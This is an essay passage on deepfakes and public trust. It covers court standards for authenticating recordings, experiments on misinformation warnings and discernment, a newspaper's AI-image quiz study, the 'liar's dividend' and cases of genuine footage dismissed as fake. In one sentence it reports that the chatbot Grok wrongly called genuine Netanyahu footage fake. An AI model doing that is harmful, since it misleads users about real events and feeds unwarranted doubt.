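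Rini mentions this loss in a footnote, which she credits to Daniel Saunders. In the nineteenth century, people from marginalised groups were often disbelieved, and video has since sometimes given such people a way to confront a disbelieving public. But Habgood-Coote notes that until the 1980s manufacturers set up photographic film for white skin, so it often hid darker faces in shadow. Still, people the public tended to disbelieve gained more from video than those it already believed.

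If audiences believed only established publishers, a witness like Frazier would need one of them to vouch for her. That would have been easy in her case, because she was willing to be identified, other bystanders had filmed the same events, and the officers wore cameras. Finding a publisher to vouch for the video would be much harder for someone who films a beating in a closed prison, has no other witness, and would be in danger if anyone learned her name. A careful editor might have to turn her away even though the video is genuine.

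The public would lose too, because established publishers can be wrong and outsiders with footage help check them. People who believed only those publishers would see such footage only when the publishers agreed to show it.

### How courts decide whether a recording is genuine

American courts regularly hear testimony from strangers. To show a recording to a jury, a party needs enough evidence for the jurors to find that the recording is what the party claims. The jurors then decide how much weight to give it.

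A party can meet this standard in two main ways. Someone who saw the event can testify that the recording is a fair and accurate picture of it. If nobody saw it, someone can explain why the equipment is reliable, which lawyers call the "silent witness" theory. In a 1976 federal case, bank robbers had locked the tellers in the vault before the camera started. Government witnesses explained how the camera worked, who had removed the film and who had handled it since, and the court accepted the pictures.

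The lower status that Rini fears for recordings is close to the one the law first gave photographs. In 1881 New York's highest court treated a photograph like a portrait by a skilled artist, useful if other testimony supported it and open to doubt like any other proof. A year later Georgia's supreme court was more trusting and called the sun, whose light made the photograph, an impartial and truthful witness. Diamantis and colleagues report that the New York approach prevailed and that courts still use it, alongside the silent witness theory.

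They ask what would happen to this system if fakes cost nothing and no examination could expose them. They call such recordings "deepest fakes". They concede that a juror who had only the recording to go on should distrust it, because the people in a lawsuit have strong reasons to use forgeries. They therefore reject the optimism of colleagues who expect experts or software to keep fakes out of court.

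Diamantis and colleagues reject pessimism about recordings because courts have always depended on evidence that people can fake. In experiments, people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Courts use testimony anyway, because lawyers can cross-examine a witness and compare her story with other evidence. Diamantis and colleagues want testimony to support recordings, whereas Rini thinks recordings keep people honest in their testimony.

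Their main example is a car crash at a junction. The plaintiff has a video in which his light is green. A stranger captured it while filming her dog doing a trick, and she didn't notice the crash. In court she swears that she used her phone's ordinary settings and that the video looks the same as when she filmed it. She brings the phone, which still has the original on it. Someone could have generated the same scene from a written description, but she has no reason to do that and then lie under oath about a dispute between strangers. The jurors can believe the video because of what they learn about her and her phone.

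Diamantis and colleagues therefore want few changes to the law. They doubt that a ban on deepfakes would deter someone who is already willing to commit perjury. They compare a rule against all recordings that could have been faked to the old rules that barred criminal defendants, people with a stake in the case and atheists from testifying. Legislatures began to abolish those rules in the 1840s. They argue that if courts do exclude recordings for this reason, they should exclude only those from witnesses with a plausible motive to lie. They also oppose a proposal to let judges forbid jurors to question a recording's authenticity. They think jurors who have become suspicious of video should bring that suspicion to court, and they call this "the system working as intended".

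The dog's owner is an easy witness to believe, because she is disinterested and available. A recorded confession is harder to trust, because a cloned voice would pass the jurors' old test of comparing it with the defendant's, and the police who supply the recording have an interest in the result. The scholars' general answer is that courts should respond to doubtful evidence by hearing more evidence. That helps people who can find more, but not someone whose only proof is a genuine clip from an anonymous account, since the court has nobody to cross-examine.

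Past cases can't show how well courts catch fakes. In September 2024 Diamantis and colleagues searched a database of American cases and found 20 that mentioned deepfakes. No court in a reported case had found that a recording in evidence was a deepfake. They point out that this shows only that courts rarely catch deepfakes. In a British custody case, a mother used deepfake audio to make her former husband seem dangerous.

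American rule-makers have also moved slowly. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence considered a rule for suspected deepfakes. Under the draft, the party challenging a recording would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated it. The other party would then have to convince the judge that it was probably genuine. The committee kept the draft in reserve rather than publishing it for comment. It did publish proposed Rule 707, which would hold evidence that openly comes from a machine to the standards for expert witnesses. Because public comment on that proposal ran into 2026, it could not take effect before December 2027 on the normal timetable, and a deepfake rule would take longer. Federal judges in late 2026 were therefore still applying the general standard for authenticity to suspected deepfakes.

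Diamantis and colleagues think the public can learn from the courts, but a court has powers that a viewer lacks. It can order a witness to appear, make her swear an oath and have an expert inspect her phone, and it can take months to decide. A viewer usually has a few seconds and no way to reach the person who filmed the clip. A newsroom can do part of this work for viewers by contacting that person, asking for the original file and comparing it with other footage.

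## What experiments show about warnings, doubt and the demand for reliable news

A newsroom that checks footage helps only the people who believe its report. An advocate of distrust can reply that suspicious people are harder to fool. Psychologists and political scientists have run many experiments that help show whether people become more accurate as they become more suspicious.

### How well people already judge the news

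A typical experiment shows participants a mix of true headlines and false ones that fact checkers have debunked, often formatted as Facebook posts, and asks how accurate each one is. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles reporting such experiments, with 303 separate estimates from 194,438 participants in 40 countries.

In 298 of the 303 estimates, participants rated true news as more accurate than false news. The average gap was large, at 1.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). But participants were slightly too suspicious. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave true headlines 0.60 on average and false ones 0.36, so they underrated true headlines by 0.40 and overrated false ones by 0.36. In the full analysis, this scepticism bias was small, at 0.32 standard deviations, and about a third of the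 estimates showed the opposite bias.

These participants made slightly bigger mistakes about true news than about false news, and Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news. The argument for general distrust assumes instead that the public is credulous.

An advocate of distrust can object that the false headlines in these experiments had already been caught by fact checkers. She could raise the same objection to the surveys of how much news is false. A researcher in November 1990, for example, would have had no grounds for listing the incubator story as false.

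People's doubt also depended on their politics. Participants were about as good at telling true from false whether or not a headline suited their side. They showed no clear bias towards belief or doubt with headlines that suited their side, but a scepticism bias of 0.58 with headlines that suited the other. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes similar work by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues, who conclude that bias mostly makes people doubt truths rather than believe falsehoods. So it is not rare for voters to accuse the media of lying only when it criticises politicians they support. Telling these voters to be more suspicious may reinforce the kind of doubt they already have too much of.

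People were no better at telling true headlines from false ones in experiments that displayed each headline's source than in experiments that hid it. This is evidence against Decaeneus's expectation that people will judge videos by who published them. It is weak evidence because the two groups of experiments used different headlines, and because a reader can reject an absurd headline without knowing its source, which she couldn't do with a flawless fake.

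### What warnings do to belief in true reports

Researchers worried early on that deepfakes would spread doubt rather than false beliefs. In an experiment they described in Good Authority in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 Britons a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the full version, which revealed the trick, and others saw shorter cuts that didn't. Those who saw the shorter cuts were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it, but 36% of them were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

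That link is hard to interpret. Vaccari and Chadwick chose at random who saw which video, but they couldn't choose who would be unsure, so something else about the unsure people may explain their lower trust. Someone who trusts social media less after seeing a good fake may also be judging its reliability more accurately. To find out whether they are, an experimenter has to test what people believe afterwards.

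Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, had 1,305 Americans read a text and then rate the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. Some read a false article, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a corrupt elite controls the news. Others read one of these articles followed by a fact-check, a warning about the spread of misinformation, or a notice that people see fairly little of it. A control group read about the restoration of a painting.

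The warning made people rate the true headlines as less credible. The false article had the same effect, but people who also read the fact-check rated the headlines about as highly as the control group did. People who read the reassuring notice rated the headlines higher than those who read the warning, but no higher than the control group. Because every headline was true, the experiment can show that warnings cause misplaced doubt but not whether they also protect people from fakes. A follow-up, *Striking the balance between fake and real*, also tested false headlines and found that neither ordinary warnings nor ones that put the threat in proportion had an overall effect on discernment.

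*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) also measured both kinds of belief. In 2022, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated true and false political claims. The table gives the American results as changes in the average rating compared with a control group.

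| What the posts contained | Belief in false claims | Doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | +0.10 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| News about misinformation, noting that it is rare | −0.27 | +0.13 |

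Only the two fact-checks improved discernment, though not in Poland, where news about misinformation made it worse unless the post noted how rare misinformation is. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a clear effect, possibly because the participants there were younger.

Even a message that improves discernment can leave people less accurate overall if most of what they see is true. The fact-check that stressed who made the claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 and belief in true ones by 0.11. If it had the same effects on people's response to all news, and doubting a true claim were as bad as believing a false one, the benefit would outweigh the harm only when more than about 23% of the news was false. For plain news about misinformation, that threshold is 47%. Acerbi and his colleagues relied on older surveys that put the actual share of false news at around 5%.

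These effects don't seem to last. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects, useful and harmful, had disappeared. One post evidently doesn't turn anyone into a nihilist. Seeing such warnings every day might keep people suspicious, but the experiment didn't test that.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of whether awareness of AI fakes does people good, an experiment on 897 Canadians in November 2023. Some participants watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Some watched a similar video about making art with AI, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, and judged whether each event had happened.

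The people who had watched the video about fake news had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the control group, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The video made them doubt genuine items as well as fake ones, and they got no better at telling the two apart. Most said that the video had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The art video had no clear effect.

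The video reduced misplaced trust no more than it reduced deserved trust. This counts against the hope that convincing fakes will do good by ending misplaced trust.

Participants in all three groups did barely better than chance, whereas Pfänder and Altay found that people tell true news from false very well. The difference probably comes from the material. Tulin and colleagues pretested their items to exclude any that were too easy, and their fakes had AI-made pictures. If a viewer can see no difference between a real picture and a fake one, a warning can only make her believe both less. As image generators improve, more people will be in that position, and the reassuring results from older headlines will apply less to the media they see.

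### Better judgement or only more suspicion

Researchers can easily mistake suspicion for better judgement, because a reader can score higher on discernment just by becoming stricter. Suppose a reader accepts 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. Her discernment, the difference between the two, is 34 points. After a lesson on fake news, she accepts 69% of the true headlines and 31% of the false ones. Her discernment has risen to 38 points, but the lesson may not have taught her anything about telling true headlines from false ones.

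Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to analyse radar, can separate the two explanations. It assumes that headlines strike a reader as more or less plausible, that true ones strike her as more plausible on average, and that she accepts any headline above some threshold. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the usual measure of her ability:

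d′ = z(share of true news accepted) − z(share of false news accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Before the lesson, d′ is 1 − 0, or 1. Afterwards it is 0.5 − (−0.5), which is also 1, so the reader is no better at judging news and has only raised her threshold.

This distinction has caused a dispute about "inoculation", or prebunking, which uses games and short videos to show people the tricks of misinformation before they encounter the real thing. Researchers reported success in early experiments. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed some of these experiments and argued that the training had made people more suspicious of all news without improving their ability to tell true from false, as Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*.

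Two larger analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, covered 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation made people more suspicious of news in general without improving that ability.

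Neither the 33 experiments nor the preprint is decisive. Stafford notes that proponents of inoculation ran the experiments, and the preprint included relatively few people who had been inoculated, according to its supporting information. Some of the measured suspicion may also come from the design of these tests, since participants who keep seeing false items have good reason to expect more. APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* points out that suspicion can arise when a study contains more false items than true ones.

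The preprint did find that financial incentives improved people's ability to tell true news from false without making them stricter. This fits Pfänder and Altay's suggestion that most people have the skill to spot the false news in these experiments but don't always have a reason to use it. It also suggests that people with money or safety at stake, like the family below the dam, may judge reports better than bored participants in an online survey.

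Practice with images seems to help too. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of lesson on 1,200 Americans. The lessons were a written description of common signs of a deepfake, pictures with those signs pointed out, a game, repeated guessing with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes deepfakes. Discernment rose by up to 13 percentage points, and participants still trusted real images as much as before.

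The videos in *Echoes of Doubt* contained no advice on how to spot a fake, which may be why they produced only doubt. People who learn that fakes exist have a reason to believe everything less, unless they also learn what to look for and can be selective. But such advice goes out of date. If images from newer generators lack the flaws that viewers learned to look for, viewers may take a fake for a photograph because they checked it and found none.

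### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

People who can't recognise a fake can still check who published it. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers who discover how easily AI could fool them turn to a source they trust or give up on news. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily that employs one of the four researchers.

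In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. Each of the 17,199 people who took it got one of two versions at random. In the AI version, readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to say whether the left one, the right one, both or neither came from AI. In the other version, readers saw pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they showed.

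Readers got 88.4% of the geography questions right but only 28% of the AI questions. Random guessing among the four answers would get 25%. More than a third of those who took the AI quiz got every question wrong, and only about 2% got all three right.

The AI quiz raised readers' worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, although most were already very worried. It also slightly lowered their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, from the public broadcasters to TikTok. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell from 2.91 to about 2.89 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

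Campante and colleagues reported a small loss of trust, 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 abstract and 0.05 in their slides from July 2026. The two figures may measure different things. In the slides, trust in each single outlet fell by roughly 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, while an index of trust in all of them fell by about 0.09.

So far, these results resemble those of the warning experiments. After readers learned that they couldn't recognise fakes, they trusted everything a little less, including a newspaper that had given them no reason to distrust it.

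Their behaviour changed in the other direction. The researchers could follow about 6,000 of the quiz-takers on the paper's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more visits per day than the others. The difference then shrank, and from the sixth day it was too small to distinguish from chance. It came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't visit more often than before. Those who had taken the AI version didn't read more articles about AI, so the extra visits weren't simply due to curiosity about the subject.

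Subscribers who had taken the AI quiz were also less likely to cancel. After five months, about 4% of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of the AI group. The researchers put the difference at 1.1 percentage points and estimate that it would be worth €456,000 a year to the paper. Yet the AI quiz made no difference to how much readers said they would pay for news.

O'Neill's remark about tap water applies here. These readers said in a survey that they trusted the newspaper slightly less, but they kept reading it, and for a few days they read it more. A pollster who had asked only about trust would have concluded that awareness of fakes had harmed the paper.

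### How a newspaper can lose trust and gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet makes errors. The variance of an outlet's reports measures how widely they scatter around the truth, and demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of ordinary outlets. A trustworthy outlet can keep some of the errors out, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

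Suppose a reader has a newspaper with a variance of 2 and a social media feed with a variance of 4. She divides her attention between them in proportion to 1 divided by each one's variance, as a statistician would when combining two independent measurements. Then fakes arrive, with Δ equal to 4.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Newspaper's share of her attention |
|---|---|---|---|
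| Before the fakes | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Fakes affect both equally (α = 1) | 6 | 8 | 57% |
| Newspaper keeps out most errors (α = 0.25) | 3 | 8 | 73% |

In the bottom row, the reader is right to trust the newspaper less, because it is less accurate than it used to be, and to read it more, because the feed has worsened much faster.

In the middle row, where the paper is no better than the feed at keeping out fakes, it loses attention even though it is still more accurate. In this example it gains attention only if α is below 0.5, the ratio of the two original variances. A newspaper that started with a variance of 1 would need an α below 0.25. So the more accurate a paper was at first, the larger the share of new errors it has to keep out, because the same added error increases a small variance proportionally more than a large one.

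The model supports part of what Decaeneus predicted. People who learn that they can't trust their eyes may start to rely on publishers. *GenAI and a Skeptical Hypothesis World* predicted that they would give up, which was wrong about these readers. The model doesn't support blanket distrust. If readers had trusted no outlet, they would have cancelled their subscriptions, and the newspaper would have had no reason to spend money on keeping fakes out. In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to invest in resisting fakes, and they generally invest more as misinformation grows because readers reward them for it.

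But readers can only reward outlets for differences they notice. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between the two groups, and many participants had a poor memory of where the picture came from. A newspaper that pays photographers may therefore get little credit for it unless something makes readers think about the difference, such as a quiz they do badly on.

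The biggest limitation of the German experiment is that most participants already had a news source they trusted. About 94% subscribed to the newspaper, and they gave it nearly full marks for trust before they learned anything about fakes. A Hungarian who trusts no outlet, or an American who told Gallup that she has no confidence in the media at all, might take the same quiz and conclude that their distrust was justified. The fact that light readers didn't change their habits hints at this.

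The alarm may also have been brief. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that the AI quiz had made no detectable difference to concern about misinformation or to trust in any outlet. The survey provides no evidence that one quiz changes attitudes permanently, but it can't prove that the original readers had calmed down, because it didn't question them again.

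The same team has run a second trial with the newspaper. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes three groups of 50,000 subscribers. One group received an article that used a quiz to teach them to spot fake videos, another received an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The trial ended in October 2025, and its registry entry lists no results. It could show whether readers still turn to the paper after it teaches them to recognise fakes, or feel able to manage without it. Because the main outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, the trial may not show whether the lesson made anyone better at judging what is true.

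## Who gains when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake

Readers who took the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz found that they could hardly tell AI images from photographs. People with something to hide can take advantage of this confusion. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, call this advantage the "liar's dividend". For example, when a real video shows a politician taking a bribe, he says that it is a deepfake, and part of the public believes him or is no longer sure.

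Chesney and Citron point out that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. Few people in 1995 would have believed a politician who said that a video of him was computer-generated. By 2026 such fakes of politicians do exist, so the excuse sounds plausible whether or not it is true.

Chesney and Citron also describe a riskier method, which is to forge evidence that contradicts the accusation, such as a video that puts the politician in another city. The risk is that experts may expose the forgery, whereas only saying "that's fake" gives them nothing new to examine.

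### Why the excuse works on reasonable people

The liar's dividend can exist even when the public reasons well. Suppose voters think there is a 20% chance that a minister takes bribes, and then a video seems to show her doing it. Using the same probabilities as in the dam footage example, the video should raise their belief to 93% if such fakes are rare, but only to 56% if they are common. If voters would want her to resign only when they were at least 60% sure, she would keep her job if fakes were common.

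The minister's denial adds no evidence, since she would make it whether she was guilty or innocent. It helps her only by reminding voters how common fakes are. If fakes really are that common, voters who settle on a probability of 0.56 are well calibrated, but a guilty minister still benefits. Voters could improve on that estimate only by finding other evidence, such as who filmed the video or where the money went.

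An innocent minister benefits too, and people who welcome general awareness of fakery have this gain in mind. Whether it outweighs the harm of letting off guilty politicians depends on how many of the damaging videos are real. Suppose there are 100 such videos, 80 genuine and 20 fake, and a typical viewer believes 90% of each kind. A public campaign about deepfakes then lowers that to 60% of each kind. (Tulin and colleagues found that their video about AI fakes had a similarly even effect, though a much smaller one.) She now wrongly condemns 12 innocent politicians instead of 18, but she lets off 32 guilty ones instead of 8. If 80 of the videos were fake and 20 genuine, the campaign would do more good than harm.

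A false claim of fakery can also help the person who makes it even if it convinces no one. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), such a claim may delay a war crimes trial and force the other side into expensive arguments between experts.

### What happened when politicians cried "fake" in experiments

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether dismissing genuine evidence as fake works. Between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 American adults each watched a short video or read a transcript of a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans.

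The researchers then invented the politician's response. Some participants saw no response. Others read a statement that called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed the politician's opponents. All participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them, and donate money. The table shows how each statement changed a combined measure of these answers, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

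| Politician's statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's hard to know what is true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear change | no clear change |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear change | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician. Among those who also read a false denial, between 32% and 34% said this. Denials that blamed opponents raised support among members of both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other.

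Video was much harder to deny, which is surprising because the theory began with deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues think people found video more believable than text. They add that the wording may have mattered, because calling a video a deepfake accuses someone of making it, while a written story can be wrong without anyone having faked it. It is reassuring that guilty politicians struggle to dismiss real videos, but an innocent politician who truthfully calls a video fake may not be believed either.

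Chesney and Citron claim that a denial works better once people know about fakes. The experiments don't fully test this, because most of them compared a denial with silence. One experiment, in which all 2,996 participants read text, compared crying "fake" with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Crying "fake" earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence that lying about a written report wins support, but weak evidence that the existence of fakes makes the lie more effective.

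It is also unclear how the lie works. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no clear change in belief, though support still rose. Some voters may know that a politician is lying and like that he fights back.

The researchers had expected the denials to also damage trust in the media, but people who read a denial trusted the media about as much as people who saw no response. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim wiped out the small gain.

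These findings predate cheap, convincing fake video. Between the two experiments with video, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and blaming opponents began to work as a response to video evidence. Greater awareness of deepfakes could explain the change, but the later experiment also recruited participants through a different company and took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high.

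A newer test found a clear benefit for politicians who called a genuine video fake. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in early 2024 with a German sample of 182 people, mostly students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and was told that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology.

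That is a large difference, but some of it probably comes from the apology, since a politician who admits having been drunk at work looks worse than one who doesn't. Without a group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the difference came from people believing the clip was fake. The participants also couldn't vote for these politicians and had little reason to care about them.

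Even after reading an apology that confirmed one of the genuine clips, people rated it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". This suggests that they already had considerable doubt.

### Genuine recordings that people called fake

The best-known early case is from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and officials said little about his health for weeks. At New Year the government released a video of him addressing the nation. He looked stiff and strange, and some critics called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the state radio station in a failed coup. Schiff and colleagues write that the deepfake allegation helped prompt it. Later forensic examinations found no sign of manipulation.

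The soldiers complained that the speech had raised doubts about whether Bongo was fit to govern. That was a fair worry even if the video was genuine, though the case is often told as a story about AI. The critics may also have been sincere. The government's secrecy about the president's illness gave them reason to distrust its video, though not to think that he was dead or that someone had replaced him.

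In July 2023, three months into Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording in which he and others talked about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. The recording was authentic, and his excuse failed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most popular replies to his statement on X and found that about 91% rejected it and only 2% accepted it.

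Many of these commenters argued that AI couldn't yet imitate three people interrupting one another, with local slang, private jokes and a satnav in the background. Others said they had long known what Ardol was like. The first argument was good in 2023 but gets weaker as voice generators improve. The second doesn't depend on technology, but it works mainly against liars the public already distrusts. The most-liked replies on X are also a poor sample of Sudanese opinion.

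The person in a recording doesn't always benefit when others doubt it, as the case of Benjamin Netanyahu shows. On 12 March 2026, the Israeli prime minister gave his first press conference since the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Social media users thought a screenshot showed six fingers on his right hand, and concluded that the video was AI-made and that he might be dead. *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Tuquero, 2026), found that a trick of the light had made part of his palm look like a finger. Netanyahu had also answered reporters' questions over a video link.

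Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop and held up both hands. According to Chopra's (2026) report for the AFP news agency, *What's real anymore?*, people called that fake too, because his cup stayed full after a large sip. When he posted a third video, with the American ambassador, they said his ears were the wrong shape. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, also produced answers calling the genuine footage fake.

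Iran gained from this. The trade publication Mediaweek reports that outlets linked to Iran called the coffee shop video a deepfake, and that Iranian state media broadcast some of the theories. An internet blackout had left many Iranians with no other source. But they also had some reason to distrust videos from Israel. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) reports that researchers at the Toronto lab had found the previous autumn that an Israeli-backed campaign was using AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. Making fakes can lead others to disbelieve the maker's genuine recordings.

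Many of the suspicious viewers in this story ended up believing anonymous accounts that said a living man was dead. They were not gullible in the usual sense, since they examined fingers, cups and ears and refused to take an official video at face value.

### Warnings that fakes are circulating

A leader who says that AI images are circulating may be telling the truth. On 17 October 2026, protests over schools and living costs in France turned into riots. Four days later in Qatar, President Emmanuel Macron complained about AI images showing "scenes that never happened", according to Boero's French-language report *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* (2026). He also criticised Donald Trump and other foreign leaders for exploiting the unrest, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

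*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), cites *Le Monde*'s reports of livestreamed looting during the riots and of apparently AI-made pictures, including one of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped. Macron's warning about AI fakes isn't an example of the liar's dividend, because he didn't deny that there had been violence and there is no evidence that he called any genuine video fake.

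But he also didn't say which images he meant or how he knew they were fake. Someone who wanted to believe the riots had been minor could use his remark to dismiss any clip of a burning car. Popular AI suggests officials should name the clip, explain how they checked it and correct themselves if they were wrong. A warning like that lowers belief in one fake without lowering belief in genuine clips.

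President Trump's warning during the Iran war was even broader. He wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that the images were "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI". Some war images certainly were AI-generated: AFP had published more than 500 debunks by April 2026, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. But a claim about burning buildings and ships in general cannot be checked, and it covers real damage as well as invented damage.

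People who use fakes to illustrate true events make such denials easier. After the strike on the Iranian elementary school, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's backpack covered in blood and dust, which AFP found was very likely AI-generated. One Reddit user thought this didn't matter because "the meaning is real", but anyone who wants to deny the strike can now truthfully say that Iran published a fake picture of it.

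### Doubt as a product

Companies learned to profit from doubt long before deepfakes. By the end of 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York and hired Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that would promote the incubator story in 1990. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised money for more research.

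The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the tobacco industry's strategy in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The industry only had to persuade people that scientists were still arguing about whether cigarettes were safe, because unsure smokers usually keep smoking and unsure legislators usually wait. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 internal document, "Doubt is our product". In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

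Doubt helps whoever gains when people do nothing. Like the cigarette companies, the minister with the video benefits from doubt, because she keeps her job unless voters become sure enough to act. A victim, an opposition party or a public health agency usually needs people to act, and so needs them to believe something first.

Smokers did trust the tobacco industry too much, as an advocate of distrust could point out. Many would have lived longer if they had disregarded the industry's statements and listened to doctors. But smokers who ignored the doctors as well would have had no new reason to quit, which would have suited the companies.

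### Arendt on people who believe nothing

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany in 1933, thought that constant lying does more harm than making people believe lies, because it leaves them both gullible and cynical. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she described audiences who would believe a fantastic story one day and learn the next day that it was false. They would then say they had known all along and admire their leaders for being clever, so being caught lying did the leaders no harm.

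Hannah Arendt argued in *Truth and Politics* (1967) that when lies completely replace facts, people lose the sense by which they find their way in the world. In a 1974 interview, she said that people who can't believe anything can't make up their minds, and "with such a people you can then do what you please."

Chesney and Citron reach a similar conclusion about deepfakes. They write that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, power goes to the people whose opinions are most prominent, who are often already in charge.

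Arendt was describing regimes that also used terror, so it is hard to say how much of the obedience she saw came from disbelief and how much from fear of the police. Her claim also has two parts that need separate evidence: that people who are lied to constantly stop believing things, and that people who believe nothing are easy to rule.

### Cynical audiences under authoritarian rule

Researchers have found that people can disbelieve their government and still obey it. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen studied Syria under Hafez al-Assad, whose officials called him the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anyone believed this, but Syrians repeated such phrases anyway, showing one another that the regime could make them say absurd things. In 2017, Assad's son Bashar dismissed an Amnesty International report on Syrian prisons by saying "You can forge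 anything these days", without offering a better account of the prisons.

Haifeng Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university for *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). Students who knew the government's political messages well were no more satisfied with the government than others, but they were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. This is only a correlation, though it fits the idea that propaganda can work as a show of strength even when it doesn't persuade.

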